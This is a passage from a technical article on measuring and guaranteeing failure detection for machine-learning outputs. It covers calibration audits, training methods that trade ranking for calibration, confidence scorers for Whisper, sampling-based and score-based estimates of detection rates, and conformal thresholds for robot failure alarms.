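A single recalibration rule can also make group differences harder to notice. Once every word in the clean-and-noisy example scores 0.825, ECE is 0 and a reliability table looks perfect, because underconfidence of 0.125 on the clean words cancels overconfidence of 0.125 on the noisy ones.

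Dey and colleagues designed an audit to find errors like these. It computes each output's residual, which is the outcome minus the score. It then multiplies the residuals of two outputs, weights the product by how similar the outputs are, and averages over many pairs. The average is zero if the scores are accurate for every kind of output, and positive if similar outputs tend to be wrong in the same direction.

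In the clean-and-noisy example, a similarity measure could give a pair of words a weight of 1 if both come from the same group and 0 otherwise. The average residual is +0.125 for clean words and −0.125 for noisy ones, so the product of two residuals from the same group averages 0.0156. Same-group pairs make up half of all pairs, so the overall weighted average is 0.0078. A test that ignores the groups weights all pairs equally and gets an average of 0.

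The audit leaves out pairs of answers to the same question because such answers often share a mistake and could cause a false alarm.

Dey and colleagues tested the audit on constructed data with two score levels and two equally common subgroups. When the subgroups' errors cancelled at each score, the audit detected them, but a test based only on the score did not. On seven calibrated datasets, the audit raised false alarms in 4.9% to 5.9% of runs, close to the intended 5%. It requires labelled outputs and can find only errors related to the features that the analyst supplies. If the analyst supplies only the noise level, for example, the audit could miss errors related to the speaker's accent.

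### Better calibration, worse ranking

Developers can also try to improve calibration during training, but this can worsen the ranking of the scores. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested whether methods known to improve calibration also help detect a classifier's errors. The study used four image classifiers on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes, and averaged each result over three training runs.

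The experiments covered five training methods. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with labels blended to match. Label smoothing sets the target for the right class slightly below 1. Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. The other two, CS-KD and an L1 penalty, also discourage overconfident outputs.

Calibration improved. For the network ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, mixup reduced ECE from 0.041 to 0.030 and focal loss reduced it to 0.016. But average AUROC was lower than with ordinary training in all 40 combinations of method, network and dataset, sometimes by a tiny amount. AUROC also fell on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, from 0.859 to between 0.848 and 0.857 with the three methods shown.

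The table gives the ResNet110 results on CIFAR-10. The third column is the error rate among released outputs, averaged over all possible review budgets. The last column is calculated from Zhu and colleagues' figures for undetected wrong labels.

| Training | AUROC | Average error rate among released outputs | Detection rate when 5% of right labels are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 0.99% | 55.0% |
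| Mixup | 0.869 | 1.51% | 58.8% |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 2.45% | 55.2% |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 1.07% | 54.2% |
| CS-KD | 0.859 | 1.80% | 56.0% |
| L1 penalty | 0.872 | 1.42% | 54.3% |
| Flat minima (proposed remedy) | 0.938 | 0.56% | 60.5% |

The harm looks more limited in the last column than in AUROC. Label smoothing lowered AUROC by almost nine points, yet it caught as many errors as ordinary training when 5% of correct labels were flagged. Most of the damage must therefore be among higher-scoring outputs, which a small review doesn't reach. Mixup raised this detection rate in six of the eight combinations of network and dataset. A team that checks only the lowest scores might lose nothing by using mixup, but a team that releases only its most confident outputs would probably release more errors.

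According to Zhu and colleagues, the conflict arises because ECE is lowest when the share of right outputs at each score matches that score, whereas finding errors requires right and wrong outputs to have different scores. The five methods reduce confidence across the board, including for right labels, which erases some of the difference in confidence between easy and hard images. Zhu and colleagues add that better calibration doesn't have to worsen the ranking.

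They also tried temperature scaling after training. Fitting the temperature on held-out images lowered AUROC slightly, and even choosing the best temperature using the test labels raised it only negligibly. Temperature scaling can reorder outputs when there are many classes, but the reordering evidently did little to help find errors here.

Their remedy is to look for flat minima, settings of the network's weights where small changes barely increase its training loss. They reason that a right label with a wide margin over its rivals should still rank first after a small change to the weights, so training for flatness should widen the gap between right and wrong outputs. They combined two existing techniques, one that averages the weights from different points in training and one that trains the network to do well even after a small harmful change to its weights. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10,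 the combination improved every column in the table and cut ECE to 0.005. On damaged versions of the images, AUROC rose from 0.795 to 0.847.

### Do newer results agree?

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, trained models to recognise actions from two inputs, video and optical flow (a record of how things move between frames). They noticed that when a model was wrong, its confidence from both inputs together was often lower than its confidence from one of them alone. Their method adds a penalty during training:

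penalty = ½ × [max(0, video confidence − combined confidence) + max(0, motion confidence − combined confidence)]

If the model's confidence is 0.90 from the video alone, 0.50 from the motion alone and 0.60 from the two together, the penalty is ½ × (0.30 + 0) = 0.15. Training can reduce the penalty by combining the inputs better or by lowering the excessive confidence from the video. The method also swaps some of the video features with motion features to create artificial failures, and trains the model to be less confident about them.

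The table compares it with ordinary training and with mixup. The detection rates are again for a threshold that flags 5% of right labels.

| Dataset | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, mixup | AUROC, new method | Detection, ordinary | Detection, mixup | Detection, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 0.883 | 0.880 | 0.920 | 48% | 50% | 58% |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 0.765 | 0.777 | 0.793 | 23% | 25% | 28% |
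| HAC | 0.893 | 0.879 | 0.915 | 33% | 44% | 61% |
| Kinetics-600 | 0.873 | 0.869 | 0.890 | 39% | 39% | 44% |

Mixup lowered AUROC on three of the four datasets but did not reduce the detection rate at this threshold, much as in Zhu and colleagues' results. It did worse in other tests on HAC that included sound, where its detection rate averaged 32% over three combinations of inputs, compared with 43% for ordinary training.

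The new method improved both measures on all four datasets. Jaeger and colleagues warn that such comparisons can mislead, because a training method changes which errors the model makes and might add some that are easy to spot. That doesn't seem to explain the improvement here, since the average error rate among released outputs also fell on every dataset. The large gain on HAC is uncertain because the percentages imply only 39 errors with ordinary training and 33 with the new method.

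Liu and colleagues didn't test recalibration after training, but Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) did in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*. Their title seems to contradict the argument about order. They looked for wrong labels in training data, using a model's confidence in each existing label to judge whether to trust it. They recalibrated the model with Platt scaling or isotonic regression, removed the least trusted examples and trained a new classifier on the rest. Across 19 datasets and four detection methods, recalibration led to significantly better classifiers.

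Recalibration can change the order of the labels here, even when it preserves the order of the predicted probabilities, because the examples carry different labels. Suppose a spam filter gives two messages a 0.40 probability of being spam, and someone has labelled the first "spam" and the second "legitimate". The model's confidence in these labels is 0.40 and 0.60, so the first label looks more suspicious. If 70% of messages scored 0.40 are actually spam, recalibration changes the confidence to 0.70 and 0.30, and the second label then looks more suspicious.

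This mattered most for rare classes. Models tended to be underconfident about them, so the uncalibrated detectors removed too many of their examples. After recalibration, the detectors removed examples from rare and common classes at about the same rate.

A team reviewing a classifier's outputs could apply the same idea by recalibrating separately for each predicted label, which the team always knows. Chibane and colleagues measured the quality of the final classifier rather than a detection rate, so their results don't show how many more failures this would catch. The benefit appeared with a few dozen calibration examples and grew little after a few hundred. Estimating how often high-scoring outputs are wrong could take far more examples, since such errors may be rare.

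### A recogniser that scores its own words

A more ambitious approach is to produce new scores from the original input. *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* does this for speech. It takes a copy of Whisper and replaces the final layer, which normally chooses the next token, with one that outputs a single number from 0 to 1. The copy receives the audio and the finished transcript, and is trained on about 1,700 hours of English recordings to predict which words the large version of Whisper transcribed correctly.

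They built a small scorer from Whisper-tiny and a large one from Whisper-large, and compared both with the softmax scores on nine test sets. The table gives AUROC for detecting wrong words.

| Test set | Softmax | Small scorer | Large scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice (same source as the training data) | 0.862 | 0.897 | 0.944 |
| LibriSpeech, clean | 0.783 | 0.887 | 0.922 |
| LibriSpeech, other | 0.809 | 0.870 | 0.920 |
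| VoxPopuli | 0.736 | 0.733 | 0.773 |
| CHiME-6 | 0.694 | 0.865 | 0.898 |
| FLEURS | 0.764 | 0.785 | 0.828 |
| French audiobooks | 0.711 | 0.810 | 0.896 |
| Italian audiobooks | 0.728 | 0.682 | 0.851 |
| Portuguese audiobooks | 0.794 | 0.774 | 0.863 |

The large scorer ranked errors better than softmax on every test set, including three in languages that its extra training didn't include. The small scorer did worse than softmax on three test sets. No strictly increasing recalibration rule could have produced the large scorer's gains.

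The biggest improvement was on CHiME-6, the dinner-party recordings, where Whisper's WER was 25.5%. If about a quarter of the transcript's words are wrong, the identity linking AUROC to detection implies that the detection rate, averaged over all review budgets, rises from about 65% to 80%. The gain at a particular small budget could be larger or smaller.

Without further training, the large scorer also worked on transcripts from another company's recogniser. Its AUROC was 0.938, compared with 0.862 for that recogniser's own confidence model and 0.821 for the small scorer. However, it requires running a second large model over all the audio, and it still gives no score to missing words.

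## How can a detection rate be measured when few outputs are checked?

The detection rates in the previous sections come from test data with a correct answer for every output. A team running a system usually has answers only for the outputs it reviewed, which it chose because their scores were low. The most common mistake is to calculate the detection rate from these outputs alone.

In the example of 1,000 outputs, the team checks the 200 that score below 0.90 and finds 75 errors. Every error it knows about was flagged, so it calculates a detection rate of 75 out of 75, or 100%. Its records don't include the 120 errors among the other 800 outputs. Any check would get 100% this way, even one that flagged outputs at random. Adding errors that users report helps a little, but users report only the errors they notice.

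### Sampling the unflagged outputs

The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged outputs too. Suppose the team checks 100 of the 800 and finds 15 errors. Each sampled output stands for eight, so there are probably about 120 missed errors:

estimated detection rate = flagged errors ÷ (flagged errors + unflagged outputs × share of sample that is wrong)

This gives 75 ÷ (75 + 800 × 0.15), or 38%. Adding up the errors found without weighting them would wrongly give 75 ÷ (75 + 15), or 83%.

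Another sample of 100 might have contained 10 errors or 20, which would have changed the estimate to 48% or 32%. The Clopper-Pearson exact method gives a 95% interval for the error rate in the unflagged group. The lower end is the error rate at which 2.5% of such samples would contain 15 or more errors, and the upper end is the rate at which 2.5% would contain 15 or fewer. These rates are 8.6% and 23.5%, which correspond to 69 and 188 missed errors, or detection rates of 52% and 28.5%. This range is wide, but it excludes the 58% implied by the scores.

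A larger sample narrows it slowly. In a batch big enough to supply them, 400 checks with the same share of errors would give an interval of 33% to 45%, and 1,600 checks would give 36% to 41%. Halving the width takes about four times as many checks. The size of the batch hardly matters: 100 checks are almost as informative about 800,000 unflagged outputs as about 800. (For 800 the interval is really about 6% narrower than the one above, because the sample covers an eighth of the group.)

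Stratified sampling gives a more precise estimate from the same number of checks. The team divides the unflagged outputs into groups that probably have different error rates and samples each group separately. Suppose 600 of the 800 come from clean recordings and 5% of them are wrong, while 200 come from noisy recordings and 45% are wrong. The missed errors then total 30 + 90 = 120, as before. The last column of the table gives the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimated number of missed errors and the real one.

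| How the 100 checks are chosen | Clean | Noisy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 800 | about 75 | about 25 | 29 |
| In proportion to group size | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| More from the noisy group | 57 | 43 | 23 |

The last row shows the best split, which samples each group in proportion to its size × √(error rate × (1 − error rate)), so more checks go where the outcomes vary most. A random sample would need about 154 checks to do as well. The team doesn't know the error rates in advance, but a rough guess from a small first sample is enough. The team then has to weight the groups differently, since each clean output checked represents about 10.5 outputs and each noisy one about 4.7.

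Scores can also define the groups. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (Welinder, Welling and Perona, 2012) credits this idea to Bennett and Carvalho. Grouping by score wouldn't help in the original example, where all 800 unflagged outputs score 0.95, but most systems give a wider range of scores.

To count words that the recogniser dropped, a team has to sample stretches of the recording and listen to them.

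### When the sample contains no errors

If all 100 sampled outputs are right, the formula gives a detection rate of 100%, which is implausibly high. A more cautious method is the rule of three, which says that when a sample of n outputs contains no errors, the error rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence.

The rule gives the highest error rate p at which a sample with no errors would still be plausible. The chance that n outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

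If 100 checked outputs contain no errors, the upper limit on the residual error rate is 3%, or 24 missed errors among 800 outputs. If the flagged group contains 75 errors, the detection rate is at least 75 ÷ 99, or 76%. If it contains only 5, the detection rate is at least 5 ÷ 29, or 17%. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence about the detection rate when failures are rare, even though the limit on the residual error rate is the same in both cases.

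The scale that Mercolli and colleagues borrowed for detection ratings is demanding by this standard. To escape the worst rating, the team would have to show that the check misses no more than one failure in five. If the check catches 75 errors for every 800 outputs it leaves unflagged, that would mean reviewing about 128 unflagged outputs and finding no errors. The best rating requires fewer than one missed failure in 10,000, which would take about 320,000 such reviews, again with no errors found.

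### Estimating the rate from scores alone

Checking outputs is expensive, so there is a strong incentive to use the scores instead. Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) is the general method behind the score-implied detection rate. It fills in a confusion matrix, the table that counts a classifier's right and wrong decisions. If "positive" means a wrong output and the check flags every output scoring below the threshold, the four formulas are:

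- flagged errors = sum of (1 − score) over flagged outputs
- flagged right outputs = sum of score over flagged outputs
- missed errors = sum of (1 − score) over unflagged outputs
- released right outputs = sum of score over unflagged outputs

| | CBPE estimate | Real number |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged errors | 55 | 75 |
| Flagged right outputs | 145 | 125 |
| Missed errors | 40 | 120 |
| Released right outputs | 760 | 680 |

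Precision, F1 and any other measure based on these four counts can be calculated from them. Kivimäki and colleagues also use their weighted coin tosses to calculate the probability of each possible value of a measure, which gives an interval.

In the worked example, that interval is roughly 49% to 67%. It is narrower than the one from 100 checks, but it doesn't contain the true rate of 38%. The interval accounts for luck in the coin tosses but is calculated as if their weights were right, so with more outputs it would narrow further around the wrong value.

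The weights can be wrong for individual outputs and still be right on average. For a classifier with two possible verdicts, *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves that if the scores are calibrated within one verdict, their average equals the share of those verdicts that are correct. With a review threshold, calibration therefore has to hold separately among flagged and unflagged outputs, not just over the whole batch.

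*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* reports an encouraging test of CBPE, in which three models picked out quasars from other objects in a sky survey. The models' F1 was about 0.8 over most of the sky but fell to about 0.2 in regions crowded with the Milky Way's stars. CBPE predicted these drops without using the true labels, after the scores had been adjusted with isotonic regression, and its estimates were off by 11% to 12% of the real F1 on average. The test covered only F1, which depends on the sum of false alarms and missed cases, so CBPE could overestimate one and underestimate the other and still look accurate.

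Flühmann and colleagues found that CBPE's estimates of F1 and precision failed badly on chest X-rays, even on images like those used for training. They did not recalibrate the scores for this comparison because temperature scaling had made no clear difference in their early experiments.

A method that uses past outputs people have already marked right or wrong did much better. It sets separate cut-offs for positive and negative predictions, so that the share of each group's scores above its cut-off matches the share of that group's predictions that were right. For example, if 85% of past negative predictions were right, their cut-off is set so that 85% of their scores lie above it. On new images, the share above the cut-off becomes the estimated accuracy. The scores don't have to be true probabilities, and on images like the training images the estimates were very accurate for every measure.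 But the method requires errors to relate to scores as they did before, which may not hold if the data change after testing.

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) likewise fit a separate correction for each class. They argue that a single correction can match overall accuracy while worsening the differences between common and rare classes. Their tool, MOVAL, also combines several kinds of confidence score. They report that, across 6,572 test settings, it reduced estimation error on real-world classification tasks by 43% compared with earlier methods.

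Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring (Abstract Reprint)*, found that a plain average of the scores often estimated accuracy better than complex alternatives on synthetic data, though the best method depended heavily on the case. A team can't tell from the scores whether the average will work well in its case. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that checking calibration requires labels from time to time, so CBPE can reduce but not remove the need for checked outputs.

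### Fitting curves to the scores

Welinder and colleagues asked how few labels a team could manage with if it also used all the unlabelled scores. Their method, semisupervised performance evaluation, doesn't treat a score of 0.95 as a 95% chance of being right. It assumes that the scores of right outputs follow one smooth curve and those of wrong outputs another:

frequency of a score = w × curve for wrong outputs + (1 − w) × curve for right outputs

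Here w is the share of outputs that are wrong. Software searches for values of w and shapes of the two curves that make both the unlabelled and the few labelled scores likely. The detection rate is the share of the area under the "wrong" curve that lies below the review threshold. Many combinations usually fit reasonably well, so the software draws many plausible ones, fills in the unknown labels under each, and reports the range of detection rates.

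Welinder and colleagues tested this method on pedestrian detectors and on simple classifiers of handwritten digits and satellite data, using sets of about 800 to 2,000 items. With 20 labels, the method was almost always more accurate than using the labels alone. On one digit classifier, the scores didn't fit the assumed curves and the estimate was biased, but its overall error was still no larger than with the labels alone.

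The method can tolerate miscalibrated scores because it estimates from the data how scores relate to correctness. But it can miss confident errors when some wrong outputs cluster at low scores and others score near the top, among the right outputs. A single smooth hump for wrong outputs may fit only the low cluster, so the method would count the high-scoring errors as right. A few random labels might not reveal the mistake. In the worked example, 12% of all outputs are confident errors, so there is a 28% chance that 10 random labels include none of them and an 8% chance that 20 include none.

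### Filling in the missing labels

Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, treat unchecked outputs as missing data and start with the widest possible bounds on the detection rate. If the team in the worked example has checked 200 flagged outputs and 100 unflagged ones, 700 labels are missing. The detection rate is 83% (75 ÷ 90) if all 700 outputs are right and 9% (75 ÷ 790) if all are wrong. These bounds require no assumptions, but they are too far apart to be useful.

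Dervovic and Cashmore use multiple imputation to narrow the range of possible detection rates. Software fills in each missing label at random, with a probability taken from a calibrated score, and calculates the detection rate as if the labels were real. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of plausible rates. They prove that this distribution is approximately normal for measures such as recall, so it can be estimated quickly without the repetition. They also show that this result holds when individual probabilities are off, as long as they are right on average.

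They tested both versions on six public datasets with 30% of the labels missing. When the missing labels were chosen at random, the quick version's recall estimates were off by 1.1 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 for an estimate that ignored the unlabelled cases. Replacing the calibrated probabilities with 0.5 for every case raised the average error to 10.3 points.

In the worked example, the method overestimates the detection rate when it uses raw scores. These scores imply a 5% chance of error for each of the 700 unchecked outputs, which adds 35 errors to the 15 found in the sample. The estimated detection rate is therefore 75 ÷ 125, or 60%, even though 15% of the 100 checked outputs were wrong. If the team first uses the sample to recalibrate the scores of unflagged outputs, the method adds 105 errors and the estimate returns to 38%.

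The reason labels are missing also matters. Dervovic and Cashmore also hid labels in a way that depended on the true answers, so the unlabelled cases contained unusually many or few positives. Multiple imputation then did worse at estimating recall than the estimate that left out the unlabelled cases. Something similar could happen if a team's unflagged labels came mostly from complaints. At the same score, outputs that nobody complained about would be more accurate than those in the complaint records, so a correction learned from those records would overestimate the errors among the outputs without complaints.

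### Correcting the scores with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference avoids this dependence on calibration. It starts with the number of errors the scores imply, then uses a random sample to estimate how far off that number is:

missed errors = sum of (1 − score) over unflagged outputs + number of unflagged outputs × average of (actual error − implied error) in the sample

The actual error is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, and the implied error is 1 minus the score. In the worked example, the scores imply 40 missed errors. In the sample, 15% of outputs are wrong, but the scores imply only 5%. The correction is therefore 800 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 80, which brings the estimate to 120 missed errors. Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the difference estimator.

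This is the same as the estimate from sampling alone, because the unflagged scores are all equal and so add no information. Scores help when they vary. Suppose the scores for the earlier 600 clean and 200 noisy outputs imply error rates of 2% and 30%, when the real rates are 5% and 45%. The scores are badly overconfident in both groups and imply only 72 errors in total, but the correction brings the estimate back to the real total of 120 on average. Because the scores correctly imply a higher error rate for the noisy outputs, using them also reduces the standard error from 29 to 25 with the same 100 checks.

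Miscalibration therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Scores that rank errors very poorly can make the estimate less precise than one based on the sample alone, and analysts can guard against this by giving the scores less weight in both parts of the formula. The method requires a random sample, or at least one in which the team knows each output's chance of selection.

It also needs enough errors in the sample. If the 100 sampled outputs were all correct, every difference between actual and implied error would be −0.05. The estimate would be zero missed errors, and the usual interval, which is based on how much the differences vary, would have zero width. The rule of three is much safer in that case.

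A team could label the most informative outputs instead of a random sample. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method that requests labels for the cases that contribute most to the uncertainty of its performance estimate. If a team calculated that uncertainty from raw confidence scores, as score × (1 − score), an output scored 0.50 would count for 0.25 and one scored 0.95 for 0.0475. Most of the labels would then go to outputs that the check had already flagged, and few to possible confident errors.

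### Errors in the reference answers

All these calculations assume that the people who check outputs mark them correctly. When errors are rare, even small checking mistakes can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose the flagged group contains 75 errors as before, but only 1% of the 800 unflagged outputs, or 8, are wrong. The true detection rate is then 75 ÷ 83, or about 90%.

If the checkers overlook 10% of errors and mark 5% of correct outputs as wrong, they would report an error rate in the unflagged group of 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.9%, almost six times the true rate. The estimated number of missed errors would rise from 8 to 47. The number of flagged errors would hardly change, at about 74, so the measured detection rate would be 61%.

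If the team knows how often its checkers make each kind of mistake, it can correct the reported rate:

real error rate = (reported rate − share of right outputs marked wrong) ÷ (1 − share of errors overlooked − share of right outputs marked wrong)

Here that is (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 1%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed rates. If the checkers actually mark 4% of right outputs as wrong and the team assumes 5%, the result is slightly below zero. It is usually a better use of time to have a second person recheck every supposed error in the unflagged sample, since there are few of them and most would be false alarms.

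Cheaper labels can sometimes replace expert labels for evaluating classifiers. Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, compared ten classifiers that judged whether documents were relevant to a search. They replaced expert labels with labels from crowd workers or with combinations of the classifiers' own outputs. For three of the four measures, the resulting scores correlated strongly with those from expert labels, and the evaluation was robust to some labelling errors.

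A strong correlation doesn't make the numbers right, however. A method that overstated every classifier's recall by 20 percentage points would have a perfect correlation. Labels built from other systems' outputs can also miss errors that the systems share. If two recognisers both transcribe "eight" as "eighty", using one to check the other counts a confident error as a correct word.

### Errors that repeat within a recording

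The intervals above treat each checked output as separate evidence, but errors often come in groups. A speech recogniser that transcribes a drug name wrongly will probably do so each time the same doctor says it. Ten such errors in one recording are much weaker evidence about other recordings than one error in each of ten recordings.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

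design effect = 1 + (outputs checked per recording − 1) × correlation within recordings

The correlation is 0 if errors don't cluster within recordings, and 1 if each recording's outputs are either all right or all wrong. Suppose the team's 100 unflagged words include 10 from each of 10 recordings, and the correlation is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the sample gives about as much information as 36 independent checks. The interval for the detection rate widens from 28.5–52% to roughly 23–64%, so it no longer excludes the 58% implied by the scores.

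The rule of three can mislead in the same way. If errors within each speaker's words were perfectly correlated, 100 error-free words from 10 speakers would amount to 10 observations, and the upper limit on the error rate would be 26%, not 3%. CBPE's intervals have the same problem because their calculation treats errors as independent.

The same caution applies to published results. The nine recognisers in Kuhn and colleagues' study all transcribed the same recordings, so one passage that is hard to hear can affect all nine transcripts.

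A team can reduce the problem by checking a few words from each of many recordings. With one word from each of 100 recordings, the design effect is 1 if no speaker appears more than once. A team that already has grouped data can estimate the interval by resampling whole recordings. Software draws recordings at random with replacement until it has as many as the original sample contained, recalculates the detection rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. With few recordings, this interval is also unreliable because every resample draws on the same few speakers.

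## Does a measured detection rate hold after deployment?

A detection rate measured in testing can become inaccurate after deployment in three ways. The inputs can change so that outputs with a given score are wrong more often, as happened with Whisper's high-scoring tokens in very loud noise. The failures can include more of the kinds that the check tends to miss. Developers can also install a new version of the model that gives higher or lower scores, so the same review threshold flags a different share of outputs.

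A change in the mix of failure types is easy to overlook, because the overall detection rate can fall while the rate for each type stays the same. Suppose a hospital tests a speech recogniser on clinic letters and then starts using it for prescriptions, which contain many more numbers. The overall rate could fall if errors in numbers are harder to detect than other errors.

| Type of error | Detection rate | Errors in letters | Flagged | Errors in prescriptions | Flagged |
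|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled words | 80% | 90 | 72 | 40 | 32 |
| Misheard numbers | 20% | 30 | 6 | 80 | 16 |
| All | | 120 | 78 (65%) | 120 | 48 (40%) |

The recogniser makes 120 errors both times, and the check catches the same share of each type. But the overall detection rate falls from 65% to 40%, and missed errors rise from 42 to 72. Reviewers might think the recogniser had improved, because they now find 48 errors instead of 78.

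If the team records the type of each error it finds, it can estimate the new mix from the flagged errors alone. Dividing the number of flagged errors of each type by that type's detection rate gives 32 ÷ 0.80 = 40 garbled words and 16 ÷ 0.20 = 80 misheard numbers. This works only if each type's detection rate still holds. It is also imprecise for errors that the check rarely catches, since flagging just four more misheard numbers would raise the estimate by 20.

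### Thresholds in fog and at night

Taylor and colleagues measured how an object detector's operating threshold performs when driving conditions change and the detector isn't retrained. The failures were missed objects, and the target was to miss at most 20% of the objects in an image, on average.

A threshold set on images from clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. A single threshold set on a mixture of images from fog, rain, snow and sandstorms still missed 25.1% of objects in the foggy images. The miss rate in fog exceeded the target in 98% of 200 random splits of the images into calibration and test halves.

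Their remedy, a separate threshold for each condition, kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4% in all four kinds of bad weather, with 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. Separate thresholds also met the target at night, but with 43 to 117 false boxes per image. No threshold could have met a much stricter target, because the detector never proposed a usable box for 11% to 18% of the objects.

The method also requires identifying the current condition. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera images alone, but this didn't reliably detect fog.

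Taylor and colleagues propose a rule for weighing false alarms against misses that uses only the probability that each box contains a real object, with no information about the weather. On new images from the collection used to fit the rule, its probabilities had an expected calibration error of only 0.0011. In fog, however, 17% of the boxes with a probability of about 9% contained real objects. An operator who accepts ten false alarms per avoided miss would set the cut-off at 9%, and would therefore discard some boxes worth keeping. Taylor and colleagues plan to add a guaranteed miss rate to the rule but haven't tested one yet.

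### Guarantees from held-out data

The separate weather thresholds come from conformal risk control, one of several conformal methods. These methods choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, using labelled cases held out from training.

A simple version works for a review threshold. Suppose a team has 99 failures from a random sample of outputs and wants to catch at least 80% of future ones. It sorts the 99 from lowest to highest confidence score and flags every new output that scores no higher than the 80th. If the next failure is of the same kind as these, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has an 80% chance of landing in the first 80 and being flagged. This works even if the scores are miscalibrated.

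Conformal risk control extends the idea to errors that come in degrees, such as the share of objects missed in an image. It chooses the highest threshold for which:

(sum of the miss rates on the calibration images + 1) ÷ (number of calibration images + 1) ≤ target

The 1 added to the numerator accounts for the next image by assuming the detector misses everything in it. With a target of 20%, the average miss rate on the calibration images can be at most 19.4% if there are 128 of them, and at most 12% if there are 10.

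The guarantee holds on average over new images and over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn, so one unlucky calibration set can still produce a threshold that misses far more than 20% of failures.

Learn-then-Test, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed, limits the chance of such bad luck. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, used it to set failure alarms for robots. They wanted few false alarms and many timely ones, so each threshold had to meet two targets. The procedure has four steps:

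1. List the candidate thresholds in advance. Podolinsky and colleagues used 181.
2. For each candidate and each target, calculate a p-value. This is the chance of calibration results at least this good if the threshold were only just failing the target.
3. Keep the candidates for which both p-values are very small.
4. From those, pick the one that catches the most failures in time. If no candidate passes, don't set a threshold at all.

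The cut-off for the p-values has to be strict because testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. Podolinsky and colleagues used 0.0025. Suppose the robot succeeded in 80 calibration runs, and false alarms should occur in no more than 20% of successful runs. A threshold passes only if it causes false alarms in at most 6 of the 80 runs, or 7.5%. With 7, the p-value would be 0.005, which is above the cut-off.

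There is at least a 90% chance that the calibration set gives either a threshold that meets both targets or no threshold.

### Alarms for robot failures

The robots in this study run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Podolinsky and colleagues trained a small network on such a model's internal states to produce a failure score at every step. Unlike a confidence score, a high value here means trouble, and the alarm goes off when the score reaches the threshold. An alarm counts as early if it comes no later than the moment when the robot's mistake becomes apparent. (A language model, Gemini, judged those moments from video, so some may be wrong.)

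They repeated the training and calibration 14 times in a simulator, each time keeping some tasks or skills out of both. The table shows averages over the runs in which Learn-then-Test found an acceptable threshold. "Seen" means new attempts at tasks used in training.

| False-alarm target | Early detection target | Runs with a threshold | False alarms, seen | Early detection, seen | False alarms, unseen | Early detection, unseen |
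|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 15% | At least 15% | 7 of 14 | 5.3% | 39.2% | 9.8% | 27.1% |
| At most 20% | At least 35% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| At most 30% | At least 45% | 7 of 14 | 15.2% | 68.2% | 24.5% | 50.6% |
| At most 50% | At least 65% | 10 of 14 | 31.1% | 84.5% | 59.2% | 77.6% |

On seen tasks, both targets held in every run that had a threshold. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of those runs, depending on the target, and the early detection target held in 57% to 90%. With a false-alarm target of 10%, no run produced a threshold.

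Podolinsky and colleagues compared this with a conformal threshold that targets only false alarms. On seen tasks, the threshold met its target in just 57% to 71% of runs, which they describe as a false sense of safety. But a conformal method guarantees only the average false-alarm rate across runs, and those averages were close to their targets, at 9.3%, 19.2% and 28.6% for targets of 10%, 20% and 30%.

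The conformal threshold did much worse on unseen tasks. With a target of 20%, its false alarms averaged 37.2%, compared with 15.5% for Learn-then-Test. Most of that difference seems to come from the safety margin that Learn-then-Test builds in. A conformal threshold with a stricter target of 10% had almost the same results as Learn-then-Test with a target of 20%:

| Method and false-alarm target | False alarms, seen | Early detection, seen | False alarms, unseen | Early detection, unseen |
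|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 10% | 9.3% | 53.4% | 15.6% | 35.3% |
| Learn-then-Test, 20% | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |

The comparison is rough because the conformal averages cover all 14 runs and the Learn-then-Test averages cover only seven. It still suggests that a team could get similar protection by setting a stricter target with a conformal method. But the team would get no warning if its data couldn't support the targets it wants.

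The share of alarms that are real can also change after deployment, even if both guaranteed rates hold. The robot failed in 58% of the simulated episodes. If false alarms occur in at most 20% of successful episodes and at least 35% of failures are detected early, at least 70% of alarms are real. If a deployed robot fails in only 5% of episodes, that guaranteed minimum falls to 8%. Operators who keep finding nothing wrong might start to ignore the alarms.

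### Why the guarantee doesn't cover unseen tasks

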